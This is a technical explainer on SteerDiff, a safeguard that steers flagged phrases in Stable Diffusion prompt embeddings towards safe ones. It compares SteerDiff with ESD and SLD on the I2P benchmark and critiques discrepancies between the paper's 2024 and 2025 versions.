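# SteerDiff: steering text-to-image diffusion models away from unsafe concepts

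## How a prompt becomes an image, and where ESD and SLD block unsafe content

SteerDiff is a safety add-on for text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. Zhang, He and Chen of the University of California, Davis, introduced it in *SteerDiff* in October 2024 and substantially revised the paper a year later. SteerDiff sits between the network that encodes the prompt and the network that generates the image. A small classifier flags unsafe phrases in the encoded prompt, a learned linear map moves them towards safe ones, and the generator then runs with its weights unchanged.

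The main points of comparison for SteerDiff are two older safeguards. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), from November 2022, corrects the image while it forms. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from March 2023, retrains the generator to stop producing a chosen concept. Each safeguard acts at a different point between prompt and image. All three teams ran their main experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly released model from 2022.

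### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion first splits a prompt, such as Zhang and colleagues' example "a man got shot", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) gives a limit of 77 tokens per prompt for versions 1.4 and 2.1. A text encoder then turns the tokens into a list of vectors, one per token, called the text embedding. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers v1.4, the encoder is a fixed, pretrained version of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. The generator receives the whole list, not a single summary of the prompt. Each vector carries information about its token and the words before it.

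The image starts as random noise in a compressed form. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers (the latent) and expands it again, so that the most computationally demanding part of generation could run on the small grid. Stable Diffusion shrinks each side by a factor of eight, turning a 512 × 512 colour image into a 64 × 64 grid with four values per cell, which holds 1/48 as many numbers.

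During training, a network called a U-Net learns to predict the noise mixed into latents by minimizing the squared error. During generation, the U-Net predicts the noise in the current latent, and the sampler removes part of it. These two steps repeat, typically about 50 times. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the finished latent into an image in one pass.

The text enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each position in the latent produces a query, and each token vector produces a key and a value. The position then receives an average of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. The text encoder runs once per prompt, but the U-Net uses the resulting embedding at every denoising step, so changing the embedding affects them all.

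One more piece matters, because ESD and SLD both build on it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a condition, by randomly replacing the condition with an empty one during training. Stable Diffusion's developers did the same with text, dropping it 10% of the time in the last stages of training. At generation time the sampler asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

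$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the text embedding, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the U-Net's noise prediction and $s$ is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight $w = s - 1$. Zhang and colleagues use a bare $\epsilon$ for SteerDiff's steering strength, which is unrelated to the noise prediction.) At $s = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher values, such as the 7.5 in CompVis' sample code, make the image follow the prompt more closely but reduce variety. Guidance takes two U-Net passes per step instead of one.

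The bracketed term in the formula is the direction in which the text pulls the image. ESD and SLD each compute such a direction for an unsafe concept and subtract it. ESD does this during a round of training, while SLD does it every time an image is generated.

### ESD changes the weights

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, begin with the distribution of images they would like the edited model to produce:

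$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The original weights are $\theta^*$, the edited ones are $\theta$, and $c$ is now the name of the concept to erase, for instance "nudity". An image loses probability to the extent that the original model associates it with the concept, and $\eta$ sets how severe the loss is. Bayes' rule, together with the standard link between noise predictions and gradients of log-probability, turns this into a target that the edited model's prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)$ should match:

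$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)]$$

The right-hand side is the guidance formula with a negative scale, $s = -\eta$. At $\eta = 1$, the target is as far from the no-text prediction as the concept's prediction is, but in the opposite direction.

Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one editable. In each update, the editable copy generates a partly denoised image from the concept's name. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that image twice, with the name and without it, and the formula combines the two predictions into a target. An optimiser then adjusts the editable copy to bring its prediction for the name closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues run 1,000 updates, each on one image. They need no photographs or labels, because the two copies produce the images and targets. After training,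 they discard the frozen copy, and the edited model generates images in the ordinary way.

The result depends heavily on which weights ESD fine-tunes. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, so its effect depends largely on the words in the prompt. With "Van Gogh" as the target, it removes the style when a prompt names the painter and barely changes other artists' styles. ESD-u tunes the remaining layers, which shape the image regardless of the prompt, so it also removes traces of Van Gogh from other painters' styles. This broader erasure is a defect when the target is an artist's style, but Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity because a prompt can produce a nude image without mentioning nudity.

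Stronger erasure also does more damage to unrelated content. In their tests of ESD-u on nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of the nudity cases and reduced a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary generated objects by 7%. Raising $\eta$ to 10 removed 92% of the cases but reduced accuracy by 34%.

### SLD corrects each denoising step

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, leave the weights alone and add a third noise prediction at each step. The first two are the usual pair, without text and with the user's prompt $c_p$. For the third, the U-Net receives a fixed text $c_S$ that lists twenty unsafe terms, from hate and harassment to weapons and cruelty. The sampler then uses

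$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma_t]$$

where $s_g$ is the ordinary guidance scale and $\gamma_t$ is the safety guidance, a weighted version of the direction from "no text" to "unsafe text":

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)] + s_m \nu_t$$

The weight $\mu$ differs from one element of the latent to the next, so that the correction can concentrate on the parts heading towards unsafe content. SLD subtracts the unsafe prediction from the prompt's prediction, element by element. Where the result is below a threshold $\lambda$, the correction applies. Elsewhere $\mu$ is zero. Within the corrected region $\mu$ is the size of the difference times a safety scale $s_S$, up to a limit of 1. (The published equation has a maximum where it needs a minimum, but the text describes the factor as clipped,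 and its remarks on large values of $s_S$ only make sense with a cap.)

SLD applies no correction during a warm-up period of $\delta$ steps, which lets the overall composition settle so that later corrections change details rather than the whole scene. It also adds a momentum term $\nu_t$, a running average of past corrections, with weight $s_m$. This term strengthens the correction for elements that keep drifting in the same direction. It accumulates during the warm-up, so the first correction applied can already be large.

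Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings, Weak, Medium, Strong and Max, and the later comparisons with SteerDiff use the last two. Strong waits seven steps before correcting the latent, with $\lambda = 0.025$ and $s_S = 2{,}000$. Max starts at the first step, with $\lambda = 1.0$ and $s_S = 5{,}000$. Both use the same momentum. The difference in the safety scale $s_S$ probably matters least because, by the formula, $\mu$ reaches its cap once two predictions differ by only 0.0005 under Strong and 0.0002 under Max. The threshold $\lambda$ matters much more. A value of 1.0 should let nearly every element through, so Max corrects almost the whole latent from the start, while Strong leaves many elements alone.

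With $\mu = 1$ everywhere and no momentum, the SLD formula reduces to $\epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S)]$. This is very close to a negative prompt, a common trick that replaces the empty text in ordinary guidance with the unsafe text. Schramowski and colleagues also observe that Max often changes an image about as much as a negative prompt does. For nude content, they found that Medium tended to produce something like a bikini, and that Strong and Max added progressively more clothing.

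### What each safeguard needs, and who can remove it

SteerDiff alters the prompt's embedding before the U-Net runs. The U-Net still makes its usual two predictions per step, but the one for the prompt uses the altered embedding.

| | Where it acts | Preparation | Extra work per image | Removal by someone who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | U-Net weights | 1,000 fine-tuning updates | None | No switch to turn off; needs retraining or the original weights |
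| SLD | Every denoising step | None | A third U-Net pass per step | Skip the correction or edit the list of unsafe terms |
| SteerDiff | Text embedding, before denoising | Training a small classifier and a linear map | A calculation on the prompt | Pass the original embedding to the U-Net |

The U-Net takes up most of the running time, so the third pass slows generation considerably. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) counts two passes per step for plain Stable Diffusion v1.4 and three for all four SLD settings, a 50% increase. Measured times show a similar increase. *SAFREE* (2024), which introduced another training-free safeguard, reports that ESD takes about 4,500 seconds to prepare and then 6.78 seconds per image, while SLD Max needs no preparation but takes 9.82 seconds per image. At those rates, ESD takes less total time than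 SLD Max after roughly 1,500 images.

Zhang and colleagues write that SteerDiff adds no significant delay, but they publish no timings. The claim is plausible. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* describes a different safeguard that also processes the prompt's tokens, mainly through two matrix multiplications, and reports that this takes 0.22% of the time needed to generate an image with v1.4. SteerDiff may take somewhat longer because it examines a prompt phrase by phrase, but it is unlikely to take as long as an extra U-Net pass at every step.

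The best argument for ESD is that it is harder to remove. Gandikota and colleagues point out that anyone who holds a model's weights can easily bypass a safeguard that operates only at generation time. Their example is the image filter that came with the first Stable Diffusion, which users could switch off because the code was public. Schramowski and colleagues saw the same problem on Lexica, a public image-generation site that produced pictures the filter would have withheld. The argument applies equally to SLD and the later SteerDiff, since deleting a few lines of code restores the original model in either case. SLD also lets users rewrite its list of unsafe terms by design, and Schramowski and colleagues warn that reversing the guidance could yield a model that generates mainly inappropriate images.

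How much this counts against SteerDiff depends on where the model runs. If a company runs the model on its own servers, nobody outside the company can access the code to remove any of the three safeguards. A safeguard that is easy to remove is also easy to update, which Zhang and colleagues present as a strength when lists of banned concepts change. ESD's permanence helps a developer who is about to publish weights, but only if no unedited copy is already in circulation, and the unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4 is free to download. A safeguard that is hard to remove may also still fail against clever prompts, which can produce unsafe content without any change to the model's code or weights.

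All of these methods are harder to apply to newer generators. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) explains that FLUX, a newer model family, replaces the U-Net with a transformer, generates images through a different procedure called flow matching, and adds a second text encoder. Erasure techniques built for Stable Diffusion transfer poorly to FLUX, and ESD's nudity erasure was weak on it. SteerDiff does not depend on the U-Net, but its linear map fits the embeddings of one text encoder, so a model with a different encoder would need a new map.

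### The test prompts and the scores

Schramowski and colleagues introduced the main benchmark in this literature, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), along with SLD. They built it from prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion. They searched Lexica with 26 keywords under seven headings (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity), collected up to 250 prompts per keyword and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts. The search matched keywords to images rather than prompt wording, so a prompt could be included because of the image it had produced.

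That explains why only 1.5% of the prompts, or about 70, count as toxic according to Perspective, an automated scorer of online comments. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that suppressing "bad" words in prompts is not a reliable protection. Any method that works on the text, including SteerDiff, therefore has a difficult task, because it must detect something unsafe in prompts that often look harmless. The 1.5% figure is limited evidence of this difficulty, though, because Perspective rates how abusive a comment is. A calm description of a wound or a naked body can score low and still contain a phrase that a classifier could catch.

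An image counts as inappropriate if either of two classifiers, Q16 or NudeNet, flags it, and the inappropriate rate is the share of images flagged. Q16 detects unsafe content in general. It was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated on a five-point scale from immoral to moral, and it flags images that resemble those with an average rating below 2.5. Because those photographs included almost no nudity, Schramowski and colleagues added NudeNet, a nudity detector. Q16 tends to flag too many images, and its creators put its false-positive rate at about the inappropriate rate they measured for SLD Max, so comparing very low rates does little to show which of two methods is safer. Papers also define nudity differently. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, while Zhang and colleagues also counted exposed breasts, buttocks and anus, so their rates are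 not comparable.

A model that always returned a blank image would score perfectly on safety, so the papers also measure quality on harmless prompts, usually 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of a reference set, and lower is better. The reference set is normally real photographs, but *SAFREE* uses images from unmodified Stable Diffusion, so its FID measures how much a safeguard changes the model's images. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better. Schramowski and colleagues instead report a CLIP distance, for which lower is better.

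## How SteerDiff finds unsafe phrases and moves them

SteerDiff has two parts, a classifier called the identifier and a linear map called the steering matrix. Zhang and colleagues train both on short phrases, so training requires neither images nor the image generator.

### The training phrases

The phrases cover the same seven categories as I2P, from hate to illegal activity. Zhang and colleagues start with 578 blacklist tokens from CoPro, a dataset of 723 harmful concepts and about 226,000 prompts. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues built CoPro in *Latent Guard* to train a filter that blocks unsafe prompts. They trained the filter on 578 of the concepts, such as "fascism" and "physical abuse", and kept the other 145 for testing. SteerDiff's tokens are presumably the same 578.

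A language model expands this list. For each token, it writes an image caption containing that exact word, then returns only the caption's phrases that could lead to unsafe images. A second instruction produces a safe counterpart for each phrase, either a harmless phrase with the opposite meaning ("killed" becomes "saved") or, if none exists, a more general harmless word. The 2025 revision reports 2,378 of these unsafe–safe pairs, about four per token, and uses them to train the steering matrix. The identifier trains on 2,378 unsafe phrases and 19,012 safe ones.

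The second instruction mixes two kinds of partner. "Saved" reverses the meaning of "killed", but a drug's name has no opposite, so its partner might be "substance", which only removes the unsafe part. SteerDiff has to fit a single matrix to both kinds of change.

### The identifier

The identifier is a small multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network that here takes a phrase's embedding and returns a probability $p$ that the phrase is unsafe. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

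$$L = -[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$$

where $y$ is 1 for an unsafe phrase and 0 for a safe one. An unsafe phrase costs about 0.1 if the network gives it $p = 0.9$, and 2.3 if the network gives it $p = 0.1$, so confident mistakes are expensive. With eight safe phrases for every unsafe one, a network that called everything safe would still be right 89% of the time on the training phrases. The error rates for safe and unsafe text therefore matter more than overall accuracy.

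At generation time, SteerDiff slides a window along the prompt and runs the identifier on each stretch of text. In the prompt "he shouted screw you", a check of single words could pass both "screw", which alone usually means a piece of hardware, and "you", which is harmless. A two-word window covers "he shouted", "shouted screw" and "screw you" in turn, and the identifier can flag the last as an insult. A narrow window misses longer phrases, but a wide one dilutes an unsafe word with harmless neighbours. Zhang and colleagues do not give the width they used.

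The window may also produce embeddings unlike those in the training data. Each token's vector reflects the words before it, so the vector for "screw" in this prompt depends partly on "he shouted", while a training phrase has no preceding text. Encoding each phrase separately would avoid the mismatch but would require many more runs of the text encoder.

### The steering matrix

When the identifier flags a phrase, SteerDiff multiplies the embedding by a matrix $W$. Training chooses the $W$ that brings the unsafe phrases as close as possible to their safe partners, by minimising

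$$\lVert e_{\text{safe}} - W e_{\text{unsafe}} \rVert^2$$

over the pairs. SteerDiff then blends the result with the original embedding $e$:

$$e_{\text{steered}} = \varepsilon\, W e + (1-\varepsilon)\, e$$

The steering strength $\varepsilon$ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which replaces the embedding with its mapped version.

A toy example shows what $W$ can learn. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an embedding has two numbers, one for the subject of the phrase and one for how violent it is. Two training pairs keep the subject and remove the violence: (2, 4) → (2, 0) and (1, 3) → (1, 0). Only one matrix satisfies both:

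$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The phrase at (2, 4) moves to (2, 0) when $\varepsilon = 1$ and to (2, 2) when $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The smaller move keeps the subject the same and halves the violence.

Now suppose that the safe partners are opposites, so the pairs are (2, 4) → (2, −4) and (1, 3) → (1, −3). The matrix becomes a reflection:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

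This $W$ still works on violent phrases, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is now enough to cancel the violence completely. But if the identifier wrongly flags a harmless phrase at (2, −4), perhaps one about a rescue, the phrase would move to (2, 4) at full strength, where the violent phrase started. The first matrix would move it to (2, 0), which is bland but not violent. With the reflection, a wrongly flagged harmless phrase ends up on the violent side whenever $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5, and Zhang and colleagues do not publish their value of $\varepsilon$.

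Real embeddings are much more complicated than the toy setting. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses 768 numbers per token, so a matrix for single token vectors has about 590,000 entries. If each phrase contributes one vector, the 2,378 pairs supply roughly three equations per unknown, and $W$ has to be a compromise between them. In the toy setting, for example, an even mix of opposite and neutral partners would make $W$ multiply violence by about −0.5. CLIP probably has no clean violence axis either. When Liu and colleagues plotted CLIP embeddings of matched safe and unsafe prompts, the two were mixed together.

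A perfect reflection is therefore unlikely, but the loss still does nothing to keep harmless phrases where they are, because every input to $W$ during training is an unsafe phrase. As evidence that $W$ moves unsafe phrases somewhere safer, Zhang and colleagues plot them before and after steering, reduced to three dimensions. As they describe it, the plot leaves out the safe partners, so it cannot show whether the steered phrases land near them. It also doesn't show what $W$ does to harmless phrases, which only the identifier protects from it.

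### How accurate the identifier is

The 2025 revision reports that the identifier correctly classifies 99.77% of I2P prompts and 99.90% of COCO captions. Latent Guard, the filter by Liu and colleagues, scores 30.13% and 85.08% in the same comparison. The identifier wrongly flags about one COCO caption in a thousand, which suggests that the mistake in the toy example is rare, at least for plain descriptions of everyday scenes.

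The I2P figure is harder to interpret. The test treats every I2P prompt as unsafe, so 99.77% is the share that the identifier flags, or all but about 11 of the 4,703 prompts. Yet in the 2024 version, unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced an inappropriate image only 30.17% of the time on I2P, so SteerDiff must steer many prompts that would have given an acceptable image anyway. Some of this is reasonable caution, since a prompt can give a safe image from one random starting point and an unsafe one from another. But steering can also change images without making them safer, and quality tests on COCO captions will mostly miss these changes because the identifier leaves nearly all of those captions alone.

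It is also surprising that a classifier trained on explicit phrases catches almost every prompt in I2P, a benchmark where only 1.5% of prompts count as toxic. In the 2024 version, a simple blacklist of the unsafe terms from SteerDiff's training set reduced the inappropriate rate on I2P from 30.17% to 17.86%. Many of the prompts that lead to unsafe images evidently contain none of those terms, so the identifier must be flagging them on some other basis.

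The classifier may have learned to recognise related meanings, as Zhang and colleagues intend, or it may partly be distinguishing user prompts from photo captions. User prompts for Stable Diffusion often include artists' names, style tags and odd punctuation, while COCO captions are plain sentences about photographs. A classifier that reacted to the style of user prompts would score well on both datasets without recognising much unsafe content. Prompt length alone could not produce this effect. If a ten-word caption triggers a false alarm one time in a thousand, a forty-word prompt with similar content should do so about four times in a thousand, far below 99.77%.

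Results from Liu and colleagues give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. They trained an ordinary safe/unsafe classifier on CLIP features, using matched pairs of CoPro prompts such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". The prompts in each pair have nearly the same wording, so the classifier can't rely much on style. On a mixture of I2P prompts and COCO captions, the classifier reached 65.4% accuracy and Latent Guard reached 70.1%. SteerDiff's identifier also reads CLIP embeddings and starts from the same kind of blacklist, but scores above 99% on both datasets. It examines phrases instead of whole prompts, which might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

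This doesn't prove that the identifier relies on style. A direct test would run it on harmless prompts written by Stable Diffusion users and on harmless sentences that contain alarming words. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives two good examples of such sentences, one about bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones" and one about medical training for gunshot wounds. Few COCO captions are like these.

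Latent Guard measures how close a prompt is to each concept on a blacklist and blocks the prompt if any similarity passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more I2P prompts but also blocks more COCO captions. Latent Guard's low scores, with 30.13% of I2P prompts caught and 85.08% of COCO captions passed, come from a single threshold. Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold for each outside dataset, which probably helps explain why their figure is much better. They also report that Latent Guard ranks a random I2P prompt as less safe than a random COCO caption about 75% of the time, a measure that does not depend on the threshold. That is still far below what SteerDiff's figures imply, so SteerDiff's identifier separates these two datasets much better than Latent Guard does, though this doesn't show which differences between them it responds to.

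### One strength and one matrix for every prompt

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 version that a hard-coded steering strength can move mildly inappropriate prompts too far and change their meaning. The formula reduces this problem somewhat because $\varepsilon$ sets the share of the violence to remove, not a fixed amount. In the first toy example, a phrase with violence 1 moves a quarter as far as a phrase with violence 4. But a mild phrase still loses the same share as a severe one, even when it didn't need to change.

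Later methods adapt the correction to the prompt or the image. *SHIFT* (2026), which steers newer transformer-based generators, multiplies its base strength by the similarity between the prompt and the unwanted concept, up to a cap, so it steers weakly when the prompt has little connection to the concept. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) adjusts the text embedding during denoising, based on a safety score for the image that the generator is expected to produce. This can account for the image as it develops, but it loses SteerDiff's main practical advantage of needing only one small calculation before denoising begins.

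SteerDiff also uses one $W$ for all seven categories, and newer evidence suggests that combining categories can be risky. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested SLD on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts, varying which category of unsafe terms SLD pushed away from. The supplement repeats the test with *SAFREE*, which works on the text embedding, as SteerDiff does. SAFREE removes the part of the embedding that lies in the directions of listed unsafe concepts. The table gives the percentage of harmful images.

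| Terms the safeguard pushes away from | SLD, sexual prompts | SAFREE, sexual prompts | SLD, violent prompts | SAFREE, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no safeguard) | 67.2 | 67.2 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| The matching category | 3.2 | 32.6 | 6.2 | 22.0 |
| Hate only | 72.4 | 72.6 | 34.6 | 41.0 |
| All categories | 48.8 | 63.0 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

On sexual prompts, pushing away from every category at once loses most of the benefit of pushing away from the correct category alone, and pushing away from hate gives slightly worse results than using no safeguard. According to Xiang and colleagues, this happens because the safe direction for one category can point partly towards another kind of harm, and because averaging several directions makes them cancel. The loss is much smaller on violent prompts, so the size of the conflict depends on the category.

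The *SAFREE* results are the closest available evidence for SteerDiff, but the comparison is imperfect because a matrix is more flexible than one averaged direction. With a third number for nudity in the toy example, $W$ could set both violence and nudity to zero without either correction interfering with the other. Conflicts would arise only where categories overlap in the embedding and their safe partners require different movements. In the 2024 version, SteerDiff's lowest inappropriate rate among the seven categories was 2.36%, for sexual content, the category where combining categories hurt SLD and *SAFREE* most. If Zhang and colleagues used the same $W$ for all seven, as their description implies, the conflict was probably not severe for SteerDiff. Training a separate matrix for each category and comparing the results would show how severe it was.

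### Whether moving one phrase is enough

The most serious doubt about the design concerns the tokens after the unsafe phrase. The text encoder adds an end-of-text token to every prompt and, as *STEDiff* (2026) describes, repeats it until the sequence has 77 tokens. If each word in "A man got shot" is one token, the embedding contains one start vector, four word vectors and 72 end-of-text vectors. All 72 come after "shot" and can carry its meaning.

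Qi and colleagues found that in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, the end-of-text token attended more to the other tokens than any other token did. This held for every prompt they measured, ordinary or adversarial. They conclude that this token gathers the meaning of the whole prompt, and their own safeguard checks prompts using only its vector. The finding follows partly from the encoder's design, since tokens cannot attend to later ones. It also covers only the encoder, so it does not show how much the image generator uses the end-of-text vectors.

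Experiments suggest that the generator relies heavily on the end-of-text vectors. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) replaced either the word vectors or the end-of-text vectors with zeros or random noise. Images matched the prompt considerably better when the end-of-text vectors were kept than when the word vectors were. *STEDiff* reports that a single end-of-text vector is enough to produce a similar image. The word vectors still affect the image, because the generator can attend to every vector in the list, as *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points out. But changing only the vector for "shot" would leave 72 others that may still encode a shooting.

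Whether this affects SteerDiff depends on what $W$ is applied to, and the 2024 and 2025 versions differ on that. In one description $W$ acts on the flagged phrase, and in another it acts on the embedding of the whole prompt. The three-dimensional plot is also described as showing "phrases" in the text but "prompts" in the caption. If $W$ acts only on the phrase, the end-of-text vectors could still carry the unsafe meaning. If $W$ acts on the whole prompt, it changes those vectors but also changes harmless words such as "man", which it was not trained on. SteerDiff's large reductions on I2P are easier to explain if $W$ acts on the whole prompt, but they do not rule out that it acts only on the phrase.

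Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, avoid this ambiguity by steering the entire prompt from the outset. They learn a direction in the embedding space that moves the whole prompt towards a safe region, so they don't need to locate an unsafe phrase. However, this gives up SteerDiff's aim of changing only the unsafe part of a prompt.

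Zhang and colleagues also do not explain how they match phrases of different lengths. The loss can only compare embeddings of the same shape. "Killed" and "saved" may each be a single token, but a three-word phrase can have a one-word partner. They could average the word vectors, pad the shorter phrase or use the end-of-text vector for each phrase. The last option would give a $W$ suited to end-of-text vectors and perhaps poorly suited to individual words, so the choice also affects which interpretation of the method makes sense.

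The code would answer most of these questions, including what values $\varepsilon$ and the window size take. Zhang and colleagues promised in October 2024 to release their code and data once the paper was accepted, and the October 2025 revision repeats the promise in the same words. Anyone who rebuilds SteerDiff from the paper alone has to guess these settings, and the result could behave quite differently from the version they tested.

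## SteerDiff, ESD and SLD on ordinary prompts

Zhang and colleagues first tested SteerDiff on the I2P prompts as users had written them, with no attacker involved. They compared plain Stable Diffusion v1.4, a blacklist of the unsafe terms from SteerDiff's training set, SLD at its two strongest settings, and SteerDiff. Each method generated three images per prompt, 14,109 in total, and Q16 and NudeNet checked them for inappropriate content. The table gives the percentage of inappropriate images reported in the 2024 version.

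| Category | Plain model | Blacklist | SLD Strong | SLD Max | SteerDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 27.27 | 19.48 | 6.49 | 3.90 | 5.63 |
| Harassment | 19.05 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 3.76 | 4.25 |
| Violence | 27.65 | 17.99 | 5.42 | 5.29 | 2.91 |
| Self-harm | 30.34 | 18.23 | 5.24 | 2.25 | 4.74 |
| Sexual content | 46.29 | 21.59 | 12.67 | 8.38 | 2.36 |
| Shocking images | 35.98 | 22.31 | 11.33 | 6.31 | 6.78 |
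| Illegal activity | 18.16 | 10.87 | 3.03 | 2.75 | 3.99 |
| Overall | 30.17 | 17.86 | 7.97 | 5.15 | 4.51 |

SteerDiff has the lowest overall rate, 85% below the plain model's. But SLD Max does better in five of the seven categories, and SteerDiff leads only in violence and sexual content. If the two had tied on sexual content, SLD Max would have had the lower overall rate. *TRCE* (2025), which introduced another erasure method, counts 931 sexual prompts in I2P, about a fifth of the total. SteerDiff's six-point lead on those prompts therefore contributes about 1.2 points to its overall lead, nearly twice the actual 0.64-point gap between the two methods.

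The 0.64-point gap amounts to about 90 images out of 14,109, few enough that Q16's false alarms alone could explain it. The gaps between SteerDiff and the plain model (26 points) or the blacklist (13 points) are far too large to be explained by false alarms alone.

The SLD baseline looks fair. Using ten images per prompt, Schramowski and colleagues measured inappropriate content rates of 39% for the plain model, 13% for SLD Strong and 9% for SLD Max, reductions of about 67% and 77%. In Zhang and colleagues' results, SLD's reductions are larger, at 74% and 83%. It is less clear why Zhang and colleagues' plain model produced so much less inappropriate content than Schramowski and colleagues' did. One possible reason is that I2P records the random seed and guidance scale behind each original image, while Zhang and colleagues describe using Stable Diffusion's default settings.

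### Where the two versions disagree

The 2025 revision raises SteerDiff's rate on sexual content from 2.36% to 6.89% but leaves the overall rate at 4.51%. If the other six categories stayed the same, the overall rate should have risen by about 0.9 points to 5.4%, which is worse than SLD Max's 5.15%.

The higher figure, 6.89%, fits better with the 2024 version's count of images in which NudeNet found exposed body parts. On the sexual prompts, the plain model produced 637 such images, SLD Strong 208, SLD Max 134 and SteerDiff 104. Three images for each of 931 prompts makes 2,793 images. A rate of 2.36% would be about 66 images, fewer than the 104 that NudeNet alone found, although the rate is supposed to include everything that either classifier flags. A rate of 6.89% would be about 192 images, which is consistent with the 104. The comparison is not conclusive, because the count may also include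 body parts, such as bellies or feet, that do not make an image inappropriate.

Zhang and colleagues also write in the revision that SteerDiff reduces inappropriate content by over 95%, but their overall rates still show a reduction of 85%. The closest figure to 95% is the 94.9% reduction in sexual content, based on the old rate for SteerDiff and the plain model's rate.

A separate table in the revision compares more methods on sexual content and gives SteerDiff a third rate, 16.33%, next to 46.29% for the plain model. The 46.29% is the share of all the plain model's images that either classifier flagged. The 16.33% equals 104 divided by 637, the two counts from the 2024 version, and the rows for SLD and two erasure methods, SPM and MACE, also match whole-number counts out of 637. These rows therefore seem to show how many nude images remain for every hundred that the plain model produced.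 On that scale the plain model would score 100%, and SteerDiff's reduction would be 84%, not the 65% implied by comparing 16.33% with 46.29%.

This affects the ranking. MACE's 17.43% in that table equals 111 divided by 637. *MACE* (2024) does report 111 detections of exposed body parts, but for all 4,703 prompts, and compared with 743 detections for its own run of the plain model. Dividing by 743 gives 14.9%, which would put MACE slightly ahead of SteerDiff instead of slightly behind.

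The 21.13% reported for AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder, also appears in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) as the success rate of an attack. If Zhang and colleagues copied that figure, they compared AdvUnlearn under attack with SteerDiff on ordinary prompts.

RACE, which adds adversarial training to ESD, has the best score in the table at 10.22%. A strong result for RACE is plausible, since *R.A.C.E* (2024) reports a rate of 5% on 142 ordinary nudity prompts, against 14% for ESD. This improvement comes with worse image quality, with an FID of 25.16 against ESD's 18.88. But the table mixes several kinds of measurement, so it can't be used to rank SteerDiff or the other methods.

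### How strong the ESD baseline is

ESD looks weak in the 2024 version, reducing nude images only from 637 to 389. In the revision, ESD's rate is about 37.5%, which implies 239 images if that rate uses the same scale as SteerDiff's 16.33%. Gandikota and colleagues report a much larger reduction in their own tests, from 796 to 134. The table compares these results with two outside tests.

| Test | ESD variant | Plain model | With ESD | Reduction |
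|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 version | Not specified | 637 | 389 | 39% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 revision | Not specified | 637 | 239 (implied) | 62% |
| Gandikota and colleagues | ESD-u | 796 | 134 | 83% |
| *MACE* | ESD-u | 743 | 123 | 83% |
| *MACE* | ESD-x | 743 | 315 | 58% |
| *TRCE* | Not specified | 34.69% | 31.15% | 10% |

The counts are not directly comparable across rows. Gandikota and colleagues and *MACE* used all of I2P with one image per prompt, while Zhang and colleagues and *TRCE* used only the sexual prompts. *MACE* counts body parts, so one image can count several times, and *TRCE* sets NudeNet to a more sensitive threshold. The reductions are more comparable than the totals, but they also depend partly on these choices.

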